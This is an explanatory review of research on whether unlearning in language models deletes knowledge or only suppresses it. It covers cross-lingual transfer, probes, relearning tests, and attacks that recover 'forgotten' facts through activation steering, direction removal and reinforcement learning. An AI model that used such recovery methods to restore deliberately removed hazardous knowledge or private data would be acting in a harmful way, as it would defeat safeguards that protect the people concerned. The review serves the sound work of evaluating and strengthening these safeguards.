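The Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions when it also answered in German. When Xiang and colleagues instructed it to answer in English, its score on those questions rose by 61 points. The gains for Russian, Chinese and Turkish questions were 30, 29 and 27 points. Models that had learned the facts in other languages gained between 5 and 33 points when they answered in the language they had learned them in.

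Xiang and colleagues report measuring these gains on the models before unlearning, so the gains are not recovered knowledge. They show that the models often understood a German question well enough to find the answer but could not express the answer in German, even though nobody had trained them to withhold anything. Similarly, a receptive bilingual may understand a question in one language but answer in another.

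The gains also help explain why unlearning transfers between languages. Pairs of languages with larger gains tended to have more transfer, with a correlation of 0.50. If English questions lead the model to facts it learned in Turkish, training on English questions can interfere with access to those facts. But the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a shared alphabet might increase both the gains and the transfer.

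### Steering the answers back

Next, Xiang and colleagues asked the model the same question in two languages, before and after unlearning, and measured how similar the activations for the two languages were at each layer. Unlearning hardly changed this similarity in the early and middle layers and changed it mostly in the late layers. They infer that unlearning mainly affects output and leaves the concepts shared across languages intact.

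The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Activations for unrelated questions are also quite similar, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, Chinese questions produced clearly different patterns before and after unlearning as early as layer 10. This account also partly conflicts with their explanation of the Turkish result. They attribute the transfer to English unlearning disrupting shared representations, but report that those representations are largely intact. Both could be true if the model still recognises the author through shared concepts but has learned to suppress the answer in any language.

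To test for suppression directly, they built a steering vector. They started with the model as it was before unlearning and made a copy unlearn a different set of authors. They ran both versions on English questions about those authors and averaged the differences in activations at each layer. This gave a direction g for each layer, which they subtracted from the activations h of the original unlearned model:

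h′ = h − α‖h‖g

Here g has length 1, ‖h‖ is the size of the activations and α sets the strength of the change. The vector contained nothing about the two forgotten authors, because it was built only from questions about other people.

Steering recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also restored some answers in the other four languages, although the steering vector came from English questions. Random vectors of the same size had a much weaker effect. Steering also worked on Gemma after gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO), with best English scores of 56 and 69 respectively.

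The percentages are probably higher than steering would usually achieve. To estimate the most that steering could recover, Xiang and colleagues chose its strength and the number of steered layers using the forgotten questions themselves, and reported the starting layer that worked best. Settings chosen for only 40 questions might do worse on others. The model had also learned the facts in a brief round of extra training just before unlearning them, and Xiang and colleagues caution that facts from a model's original training may respond differently.

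The main finding still holds. A few steering directions and a choice of strength can't supply the birthplaces and prizes of people who weren't used to build those directions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights. Unlearning had therefore suppressed, rather than destroyed, at least half of the targeted knowledge in Qwen. The rest may have been destroyed, or the direction may have matched those questions only approximately.

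Xiang and colleagues describe the method as a possible attack by someone who can alter the model's activations and knows what kind of information it has unlearned. But their way of building the vector also requires the model from before unlearning, which still gives the answers. An attacker without that model would have to find the vector some other way, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model kept than of how easily someone could extract it.

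### Disagreement over how far forgetting spreads

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Multilingual Amnesia* that unlearning mostly stays within one language. They taught Aya-Expanse-8B the TOFU biographies in ten languages and had it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. One of them, the fictitious Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had supposedly won the Prix Goncourt. After English unlearning, the model answered an English question about his awards with the made-up "Pearl of the Persia award", but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. After French unlearning, it failed in both languages, and its French answer repeated a fragment of a name over and over.

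The choice of languages may explain much of why Farashah and colleagues found less transfer than Xiang and colleagues. Only three of the ten languages (English, French and Indonesian) use the Latin alphabet, and most of the other pairs have different scripts. Qwen also showed little transfer between languages with different scripts. Even when it had learned the facts in all five languages, the average loss was 12 points for such pairs, compared with 37 for pairs that share the Latin alphabet. Both averages were lower when it had learned the facts in only one language, so the number of languages in which a model learns the facts does not seem to explain the difference.

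Changes to names may also matter. The French version of the question about awards calls the author "Al-Koweïtien". If unlearning teaches a model to react to a particular name, the model could still answer when the name is changed. No one has tested how much of the apparent effect of language comes from these changes.

Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning did transfer between some pairs of languages. They compared the average probability per token of the correct answer after unlearning with the same figure from before. With one method, the ratio of after to before was 0.38 in Russian after English unlearning, and 0.20 in English after Russian unlearning. For an answer of 20 tokens, a ratio of 0.38 would reduce the probability of the whole answer to 0.38²⁰, or about four billionths, of its former value. But the model might still state the right fact in other words, so this measure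 can't be compared directly with the scores for Qwen, which depend on what the model wrote.

Farashah and colleagues also tested whether forgetting spreads more between related languages. The best predictor was similarity in syntax, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which would account for at most 16% of the variation. They also found that the amount of training text in each language, which an earlier study by Taiming Lu and Philipp Koehn had emphasised, was not enough to explain the pattern.

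In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing national stereotypes. It then gave stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages. A general habit of declining to stereotype people may spread to other languages more easily than the loss of one author's biography.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, reported a more pessimistic result. When models were trained to forget 20 authors, most methods failed to remove the facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. But after unlearning in English, most of them also failed TOFU's statistical test in English. Their failure in Spanish therefore doesn't show that unlearning worked only in English. The test is also harder to pass with 20 authors than with two.

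The exception was Lizzo and Heck's own method, which looks for directions in the model's weights that encode the unwanted facts, separates them from those used for other tasks, and removes them. In Llama 3, unlearning in English with this method passed the test in both English and Spanish. Removing only the directions common to all the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing those specific to one language mainly affected that language. This supports the idea of a shared store of facts, with additional parts for each language.

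Their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, compared two ways of writing the same Hindi questions. English unlearning passed when the questions were in Latin letters but failed when they were in ordinary Hindi script. Bilingual reviewers had approved at least 94% of a sample of each version, so poor translation is an unlikely explanation. Since the language and the facts were the same, the result suggests that differences in script account for part of the apparent barrier between languages.

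In another experiment, forgetting spread well beyond the facts it was meant to remove. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* taught Llama 3.1, in ten languages, real facts about events after its release, then tested six unlearning methods. Each fact to forget, such as one about Hurricane Helene, had a similar fact to keep, such as one about Hurricane Milton. It also trained a control model on only the facts to keep. The table shows the average word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for two of the methods.

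| Model | Facts to forget, unlearning language | Facts to forget, other languages | Neighbours, unlearning language | Neighbours, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Control | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Scores were higher in the other languages than in the language of unlearning, so the researchers call the forgetting incomplete. But those scores were still below the control's, so the averages are not evidence that knowledge remained. The scores for some individual language pairs are. With a method called gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.01 in Bengali.

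Performance on the neighbours held up in the language of unlearning, where the retain set protected them, but fell by about half in the other languages. Much of the forgetting in those languages therefore seems to be general damage. One reason may be that this model had to forget half of the facts it had just learned, compared with 1% in the main experiments with Qwen and Aya. When the researchers tried to confine forgetting to one language, none of the six methods succeeded.

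Bronec and Helcl say that studies of unlearning across languages are hard to compare because they use such different datasets and measures. Differences in alphabet, measurement and amount of unlearning are enough to explain much of the disagreement among their results, but only an experiment that varies them one at a time could show how much each contributes.

### Scoring a fact across languages

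Separate scores for each language can hide what happened to individual facts. A model that answers half the questions correctly in English and half in German might know the same half in both languages, or it might know every fact in one language or the other. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore score each fact across languages:

forgetting score = 1 − share of languages in which the model answers correctly

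Their separability score is the chance that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than one from the retain set. A score of 1 means that unlearning separated the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their persistence score follows facts from one language to another:

persistence from A to B = facts wrong in A but right in B ÷ facts wrong in A

If a model gets 30 of the forgotten facts wrong in German and answers 6 of those correctly in Russian, persistence from German to Russian is 0.2.

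Hwang and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 invented profiles in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of them in the same eight. They also tested it in Spanish and Afrikaans. When the model had to unlearn 1% of the facts, the unlearning method NPO reached a separability of 0.91 in the eight languages and 0.66 in the other two. At 5%, these scores fell to 0.59 and 0.56. Average persistence among the eight languages was 0.15 at 1%, 0.37 at 3% and 0.31 at 5%. Even unlearning the facts in every language the model had learned them in did not consistently remove them.

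A low separability score in Spanish or Afrikaans is ambiguous. The model might still know the facts it was supposed to forget, or it might never have been able to give many of the facts in those languages, including those it was supposed to keep. Either way, the two sets of facts would look alike.

A high separability score can also mislead when the forget set is small. One percent of the 3,800 facts is 38. If unlearning also damaged 5% of the others, another 188 facts would look forgotten, about five times the size of the forget set. Hwang and colleagues add a second version of the score to expose this. A method that removes parts of the network scored 0.90 on the version described above, about as well as NPO, but 0.08 on the second version, where NPO scored 0.48.

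Interpreting persistence requires a baseline from before unlearning. At 3%, the model still answered correctly in another language, on average, for 44% of the facts it got wrong in Tamil, compared with 17% of those it got wrong in English. The model may be worse at Tamil, in which case it would have known many facts in English but not in Tamil even before unlearning. Reporting the same score from before unlearning would show how much of the gap was new.

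### What an answer in another language can show

After English unlearning, the Aya model still named the Prix Goncourt in French, so it hadn't lost the fact entirely. But it had learned about the prize in both languages and may have stored the two versions partly separately. Unlearning might have erased the English version completely without affecting the French one. The French answer therefore isn't evidence that unlearning suppressed the English version rather than erasing it.

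This distinction matters for whether a model still understands what it has learned not to say, but it may not matter for privacy. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck argue that one way of getting the information out is enough to show that it is still accessible, even if the model passes a fixed test. If a model reveals someone's address in Hindi, that person has little reason to care whether it has truly forgotten the address in English.

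Participants in the Nain tests heard Inuttitut and answered in English. Most of these experiments instead translate both the question and the answer, which avoids the suppressed language entirely. A closer equivalent would be to ask a model in the language of unlearning and have it answer in another language.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested a model after unlearning by asking questions in one language and requiring answers in another. On facts the model was meant to forget, the average overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Scores also fell on facts it was meant to keep, so at least part of the drop came from the difficulty of switching languages. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had stopped understanding the questions.

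Teaching the facts in only one language rules out separate versions of them in different languages, but the translation test can then miss knowledge that remains. After Gemma had learned and unlearned the facts in English, its German score fell from 86 to 13, so a translated question would have suggested that little was left. But steering brought back nearly everything, which shows that the suppression had reached German too. Steering also restored the answers to English questions, which is better evidence than a French answer that knowledge survived in the language of unlearning.

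Xiang and colleagues could test comprehension more directly with a model they already have. After Qwen learned the facts in all five languages and unlearned two authors in German, it scored about 11 on those authors in German and 56 in English. The researchers could ask it about them in German and tell it to answer in English. If it still scored about 56, German unlearning would have left its understanding of the German questions largely intact. A much lower score would suggest damage to comprehension, provided that the model could still answer German questions in English about the authors it was supposed to remember.

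## Evidence from inside the network

Steering a model's activations brought back facts that the model no longer stated in any language tested, so training had left at least some of those facts in the weights. This is not very surprising, because training changes whatever lowers the loss, and changing only the last step before the output is often enough to stop a network from giving an answer.

### Why training can stop at the last step

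Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input x is 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w, and each output multiplies the result by a weight of its own:

h = w·x

identifying French = a·h

writing French = b·h

All three weights start at 1. A developer wants the network to go on identifying French but never to write it. She leaves a at 1 and trains w and b on French texts to reduce

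total loss = (b·w)² + (w − 1)²

The first term is the forget loss, which is zero if either weight is zero. The second is the retain loss, which is zero only when w is 1. The total is therefore zero only when w is 1 and b is 0. If each training step moves a weight by a tenth of its gradient, w first falls to about 0.72, because reducing either weight lowers the total at the start. The retain loss then brings w back to 1 while b continues towards zero. The trained network doesn't write French, but its hidden unit distinguishes French from other text as well as before.

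Allowing a to change makes little difference. The retained output now requires a·w = 1, so w still can't be zero. With very small steps from the same starting point, training ends with w = 0.79, a = 1.27 and b = 0.

The argument fails if no retained output uses the hidden unit. The loss is then (b·w)², and the two weights shrink together. By the time each has reached 0.1, the output has fallen to 0.01 and the hidden signal has lost 90% of its strength. The argument also depends on where the knowledge is stored. If the hidden unit recognised an author and b linked that author to a birthplace, setting b to zero would delete the network's knowledge of the birthplace, though the network would still recognise the author.

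Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a more general result about the last layer of a language model. That layer turns the final activations into one score per token, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores almost equally, the output can reveal almost nothing about information stored along that direction. Let ε be the largest departure from an equal rise, let s² be the variance that the sensitive information produces along the direction, and let τ² be the variance of the noise there. If both are normally distributed, then

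information in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + s²/τ²)

information in the output ≤ ε² × s²

When s² is three times τ², the activations carry at least one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If ε is zero, the output carries none of that information. The theorem therefore shows that a model can hold information without revealing it in its output. Measurements are needed to determine whether unlearning produces such models.

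Some measurements fit the two-layer picture. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found that in ResNet-18, an image classifier, the later layers held about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss on one dataset. The early and intermediate layers hardly changed. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changed Qwen's activations mostly in the last third of its layers. But *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers of a language model produced poor unlearning, despite the large gradients there. Effective unlearning apparently involves changes further back in the network than the single weight b.

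### When a suppressed feature can come back

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies networks small enough that each feature can be traced exactly. Each network compresses 16 numbers, most of them zero, into four and tries to reconstruct all 16, so features have to share directions. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so removing the axis removes both. Removing it raised the network's error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training B's output towards zero, with the first layer frozen, left the error on A unchanged.

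Each output in these networks ends with a threshold:

output = max(0, score + bias)

Suppose the score is 0.4 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A bias of −0.5 makes the output zero in both cases. A bias of −0.2 gives outputs of 0.2 and 0, so B is detectable again. Samanta and colleagues restored B's old bias in 100 suppressed networks and changed nothing else. An input containing B then had a 0.815 chance of producing a higher output than one without it, up from 0.505, which is about what guessing would give. The recovery was partial. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of inputs without B, the networks detected only 35.5% of those containing it.

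They also tried replacing the threshold with the absolute value of the score. This made B's output much larger, but it was even larger for inputs that contained only A, and the chance of ranking a pair correctly fell to 0.159. Anyone who checked only whether B's output returned would have counted this as a success.

Restoring the bias stopped working once training could alter the earlier layers. In networks with an additional trainable layer, restoring it brought the ranking score only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When the first layer trained at the same rate as the rest, B's contribution to the hidden layer shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not help (0.501). The score of a linear probe for B also fell almost to chance. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected some trace of B, scoring 0.722, down from 0.931, but adding a little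 noise to the activations reduced its score to 0.502.

The loss on B's own output was not the main cause of this fading. Starting from suppressed networks, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with B always absent from the input, it stayed at exactly 0.2. Training B's output alone reduced it only to 0.176. B occurred independently of the other features, so its signal could not help to predict them and merely got in their way. With the rest of the network held fixed, the cost is

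added error = (variance of B ÷ 16) × (total squared disturbance per unit of B)

and training reduces that error by shrinking B.

A retain loss can therefore preserve a feature or gradually weaken it. In the two-layer example, it preserves the French signal because a retained output depends on it, and it weakens B because B makes the retained outputs worse. By analogy, a language model might keep a representation that other tasks use and lose one that only interferes with them. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large models follow the same dynamics, and knowledge in a language model is rarely as independent of everything else as B was.

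### Transplanted features

The restoration test in Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Suppression or Deletion*, used a larger network, the image classifier ViT-B/16. The researchers made it unlearn one class of image with each of 12 methods, choosing birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another. Using sparse autoencoders, they identified features specific to the class. They then showed the original and unlearned models the same picture and adjusted those features in the unlearned model:

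new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The unlearned model's remaining layers classified the result. If accuracy on the class returned, the researchers counted it as suppressed rather than deleted. These are the accuracies after they intervened at the deepest layer tested:

| Unlearning method | Birds | Gas pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Eight methods, including random relabelling and retraining on the other classes | 87–100% | 82–100% |
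| SSD, which dampens selected weights | 48% | 39% |
| CF-K | 27% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent one | 0% | 1% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% |

On this evidence, EU-K came closest to erasure. But the formula uses values from the original model, so the test adds information about birds to the network whose knowledge of birds it is meant to measure. The retrained model, for example, learned only the other classes during its final training, yet restoration raised its accuracy from 0 to 99% on both datasets. Jang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to features left over from earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a huge image collection. They may well be right, in which case the retrained model was not a control that had never been trained on birds. The amplified values transplanted from the original model might also have supplied much of the answer, and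 only a model that had never seen a bird could separate the two explanations.

The low scores are ambiguous too. The model unlearned with Bad-T recognised 9.5% of birds before restoration and less than 1% afterwards, so the intervention destroyed ability the model still had. With EU-K, the layers retrained from scratch may have been unable to interpret the transplanted features, whatever the earlier layers still encoded.

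### Traces in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights directly in two language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Each layer of these models contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

block output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, and the multipliers m depend on the text. Passing a single vector through the model's output layer gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens sometimes have an obvious theme. For one vector, these include "Harry", "Pot" and "Hog". With help from GPT-4, the researchers found such vectors for 285 concepts. They added noise to each candidate vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar.

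They then made the models unlearn the concepts and compared each vector's 200 highest-scoring tokens before and after. Token overlap in the table is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Answer overlap measures how closely LLaMA's answers after unlearning resembled its earlier ones.

| Method | Token overlap, LLaMA | Token overlap, OLMo | Answer overlap, target concept | Answer overlap, other concepts |
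|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.377 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| RMU, enhanced version | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.269 | 0.487 |
| MEMIT, trained towards maximum uncertainty | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.672 | 0.973 |

Gradient ascent and the preference methods changed the model's answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors. MEMIT, which edits the weights thought to store a fact, changed both more and did less damage to other concepts. Among the methods a developer might use, MEMIT shows the strongest evidence here of having removed something. Needle, which damages only the concept vector, is a benchmark that relies on the researchers already knowing where that vector is.

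Needle's results also limit what the test can establish. Destroying the vector left an answer overlap of 0.672, so much of LLaMA's ability to answer questions about a concept came from other weights. Hong and colleagues therefore treat changing the vector as necessary but not sufficient for erasure. An intact vector doesn't prove that the model can still use the knowledge, either. The original RMU trains only three layers, so a vector in any other layer would look untouched even if the model could no longer use it.

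To find out whether the models still used the vectors, the researchers measured the vectors' multipliers on questions about ten concepts. The average was 2.50 in the original LLaMA and 1.42 after DPO. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised it, in one case to 2.92, which suggests that DPO had reduced the model's use of the vectors without disabling them. But most of these prompts raised the multipliers by a similar amount in the original model, so they seem to increase the use of a concept generally rather than reverse unlearning specifically.

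### The geometry of known and unknown names

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of knowledge that requires no trained probe. They gave a model a question and answer about Harry Potter and then the same text with invented names, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If the model knows about Harry Potter, the differences from many such texts should point in much the same direction. The researchers divided them into ten batches, averaged each batch, scaled the averages to length 1 and computed

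scatter = average squared distance between batches = 2 − 2 × average cosine similarity

Scatter is 0 if all the batches point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

In all ten open models, this measure was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had encountered. The gap was large in Llama-3-8B (0.42 against 1.27) and tiny in Qwen2.5-14B (1.12 against 1.15). Unfamiliarity may not explain the gap, because the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions were a random sample about many different people. Replacing the names of many people would probably scatter the differences even in a model that knew them all. A set of questions about many real authors would have been a better comparison.

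Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to two Llama models and a Qwen model, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects to forget. They conclude that gradient ascent and DPO leave the geometry largely intact and that RMU disturbs it more. Their measurements are less tidy than that:

| Model and subject | Scatter before | After gradient ascent | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
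| Llama 3, Harry Potter | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3, Shakespeare | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, Star Wars | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

RMU produced the highest scatter of any unlearned model when applied to Qwen, but it barely affected either Llama model. Gradient ascent made Qwen's representation of all three subjects more coherent, though it is very unlikely that Qwen knew them better as a result. The test for successful unlearning was also lenient. It required an overlap with the correct answers below 0.10, and in five of the nine combinations of model and subject, the model already met that standard before unlearning.

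The researchers hoped that scatter would predict how easily knowledge could be recovered. Models with more scatter gained less from worked examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but those examples changed the unlearned models' accuracy by no more than 12 percentage points in either direction. Under two other kinds of attack, models with more dispersion on related measures recovered more knowledge. The method takes little compute and doesn't require a copy of the model from before unlearning, but researchers can't yet use it to certify that anything has been erased.

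### Redirecting a model towards ignorance

LUNAR, introduced by Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, trains a model to process questions about forgotten material as if they were unanswerable. The developer collects questions the model already declines, for instance about imaginary countries, and computes

r = average activations on declined questions − average activations on the forget set

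Training then adjusts one weight matrix, usually in a single layer, so that the activations a on each question in the forget set become a + r, while those on the retain set stay unchanged. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the model unlearned with LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. The control, a model retrained without the contract, made up a wrong date. LUNAR's answer is more useful to a reader, but it doesn't match the control's.

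The formula itself gives a reason to doubt that LUNAR erases anything. Take two questions with activations a₁ and a₂. After an exact shift,

(a₁ + r) − (a₂ + r) = a₁ − a₂

Adding the same vector to two activations moves both to a region that produces replies like "I don't know", but it leaves the differences between them intact. Shen and colleagues nonetheless reported that LUNAR withstood several attacks by someone with access to the weights.

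An audit in 2026 reached a different conclusion. The auditor applied LUNAR to Llama-2-7B, again with invented contracts, and the model gave the right answer about 5% of the time. With 16 attempts per question, it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once. The auditor then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that resembled the correct ones, and single-attempt accuracy rose to 60%. Most of the resulting changes were in layers before the one LUNAR had altered, so training had bypassed the redirection without undoing it. However, some of the gain could be new learning, because the reward reveals which guesses are right.

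A second experiment avoids that problem because it involved no training. The auditor used both the original and the unlearned weights to identify the main direction of LUNAR's change. Removing that direction restored every answer, but doing so is close to reinstalling the old model. For a stronger test, the auditor estimated the direction without the original weights, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on questions it refused with those on questions it answered. Removing the estimated direction brought accuracy to 45%. As with the steering vectors for Qwen and Gemma, one direction could not contain all the missing answers, so the unlearned model must have supplied them. However, the contracts were synthetic and the edit was confined to one layer. Knowledge might be harder to recover if it came from a model's original training or if the edit were spread over many layers.

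### What a probe can show

When an intervention changes a model's answers, the evidence comes from the model's own behavior. A probe is trained separately from the model. Even when it succeeds, the probe may have learned the answer itself rather than read it from the model, or the model may not use the information the probe reads.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that write an answer instead of choosing from a list. They took the unlearned model's output layer, retrained it on part of the forget set to read activations from an earlier layer, and tested it on the remaining questions. When asked the year of a party held for Elton John, LLaMA2-7B answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but the probe at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. Models unlearned with RMU had looked robust to linear probes, but these more capable probes recovered information from them too. The researchers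 then trained a model against such probes, using a method they call PARS. On TOFU, PARS left no correct answers by their main measure and cut leakage over 64 attempts by 82.7%. This is stronger evidence of erasure than they found for the methods they compared it with, though a kind of probe they didn't train against might still recover the answers.

More capable probes find more, but they are also more open to the first objection. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) says that a sufficiently expressive classifier might learn any task from the activations it receives. Testing the probe on new questions is a partial safeguard. It rules out simple memorisation, unless a test question is about the same person or event as a training question and has the same answer.

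Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they would assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so whatever accuracy the probe achieves should reflect its own capacity to learn:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

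A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one shows very little about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity (a small gap between the two scores) as a sign that the probe's success cannot be interpreted.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind this check, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The paper tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

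A control with random labels also has to account for any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels outscored those trained on the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

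Even a well-chosen control task may be inadequate for unlearned facts. TOFU's fictitious authors have names that suit their birthplaces, so a probe might learn to infer the country from the name. That probe would do badly on randomly assigned birthplaces and so appear highly selective, even though it detected nothing the model had learned from the biographies. A never-trained control exposes the problem, because the same kind of probe would do just as well on a model that was never trained on the biographies. In the Elton John example, the informative comparison would be with a probe trained in the same way on a model that was never trained on the news story.

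The control does not resolve the second objection. If the probe finds the birthplace in the unlearned model and not in the control, the birthplace has not been erased, but the model might still be unable to use it. In the two-layer network, a probe on the hidden unit would detect French perfectly, but the output that once wrote French would not use that unit's signal. In the networks that Samanta and colleagues studied, decision trees could find traces of B that the network's own output could not recover with its old bias. Such traces are latent knowledge in a weak sense, but they are not comprehension if the model cannot use them.

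Only an intervention on the model can show that it uses the information, and only if the intervention could not have supplied the answer itself. Hong and colleagues' noise meets this requirement because it changed the model's answers about Harry Potter, though damaging a vector adds no information about him. The direction estimated in the LUNAR audit also meets it, but the features transplanted between image classifiers do not. The intervention should also restore correct answers, not just produce more answers, and the absolute-value change failed to do this. A further check would be to apply the LUNAR direction to a model that was never trained on the contracts. That model should stop answering that it doesn't know and start inventing dates, which should be right no more often than guesses.

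## Retraining as a test of what was kept

To steer a model or train a probe, a researcher has to decide where in the network to look. Retraining doesn't require this choice, because it uses the same process that stored the knowledge to find it. In a relearning test, the researcher briefly retrains the unlearned model and checks whether the lost knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it for the first time. This is the machine counterpart of savings in people, the faster relearning of forgotten material.

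In the simplest version of the test, a researcher retrains the model on the facts it was supposed to forget. If the model then states them correctly, it may have kept them all along, or it may have just learned them from the retraining. Timing the retraining helps only if the researcher knows how long the model would take to learn the facts for the first time, and some unlearning methods are designed to slow down later training.

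A better design divides the facts the model was trained to forget into two groups, retrains the model on one group, and tests it on the other. If unlearning gave the model a general habit of avoiding such questions, practice at answering some of them should weaken the habit for all of them. If the facts are gone, retraining on one person's birthplace can't teach the model another's. The design is valid only if nobody could infer the test facts from the retraining facts. Birth years of unrelated people meet this condition, but facts about a single novel mostly don't, because each reveals something about the others.

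Even with independent facts, retraining can raise a score without uncovering anything. It may teach the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, or which years are plausible. A never-trained control that goes through the same retraining shows how large this effect is, and the researcher can subtract it:

recovered fraction = (relearned score − control score) ÷ (original score − control score)

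Suppose the original model answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the control 32%, and the unlearned model 65% after retraining. The recovered fraction is (65 − 32) ÷ (70 − 32) = 0.87. Without subtracting the control's score, the result would be 0.93, and a model that had lost everything and scored 32%, like the control, would get 0.46 instead of 0. Ideally, the original model goes through the same retraining, so that all three have had equal practice.

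### Old facts and invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the divided design. Their definition of removal concerns the weights and does not depend on how the model behaves. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the model had learned that year instead. If unlearning removes the date completely, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases, so nobody could work out the year from them by any method. In symbols,

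I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on the test facts after retraining shows that this information is not zero. Low accuracy doesn't show that it is zero, because retraining may have failed to bring out what was there.

The researchers used four sets of questions, each with four possible answers. One set asked for the years of major events in the twentieth century, one came from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and one came from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. The fourth asked for the birth years of people with randomly generated names. The model, Llama 3 8B, had learned the first three kinds of fact in its original training, and the researchers taught it the birth years. To keep the facts independent, they took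 the MMLU test questions from different subjects than the retraining questions. They also discarded WMDP questions that tested a skill or resembled one another, which left 785 of 3,260. In each experiment they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

The researchers tried the representation-scrambling method RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. They compared models whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. For facts from the original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on the test facts after every method. For the birthdays, recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods.

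These percentages are ratios with no control subtracted. Deeb and Roger ran a control for the birthdays, in which a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after retraining. Guessing would give 25%, and chance may explain much of the difference, since the margin of error was as large as 5.5 points. Subtracting a similar control would lower the 88% figure without overturning the conclusion. For example, if the original model scored 68% and the control 32%, a ratio of 88% would correspond to a recovered fraction of 0.77.

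The control matters more for the birthdays. The original model had just learned them and presumably got nearly all of them right, so a ratio below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%, close to the control's 31.2%. By this test, gradient ascent and training on wrong answers nearly erased the birthdays.

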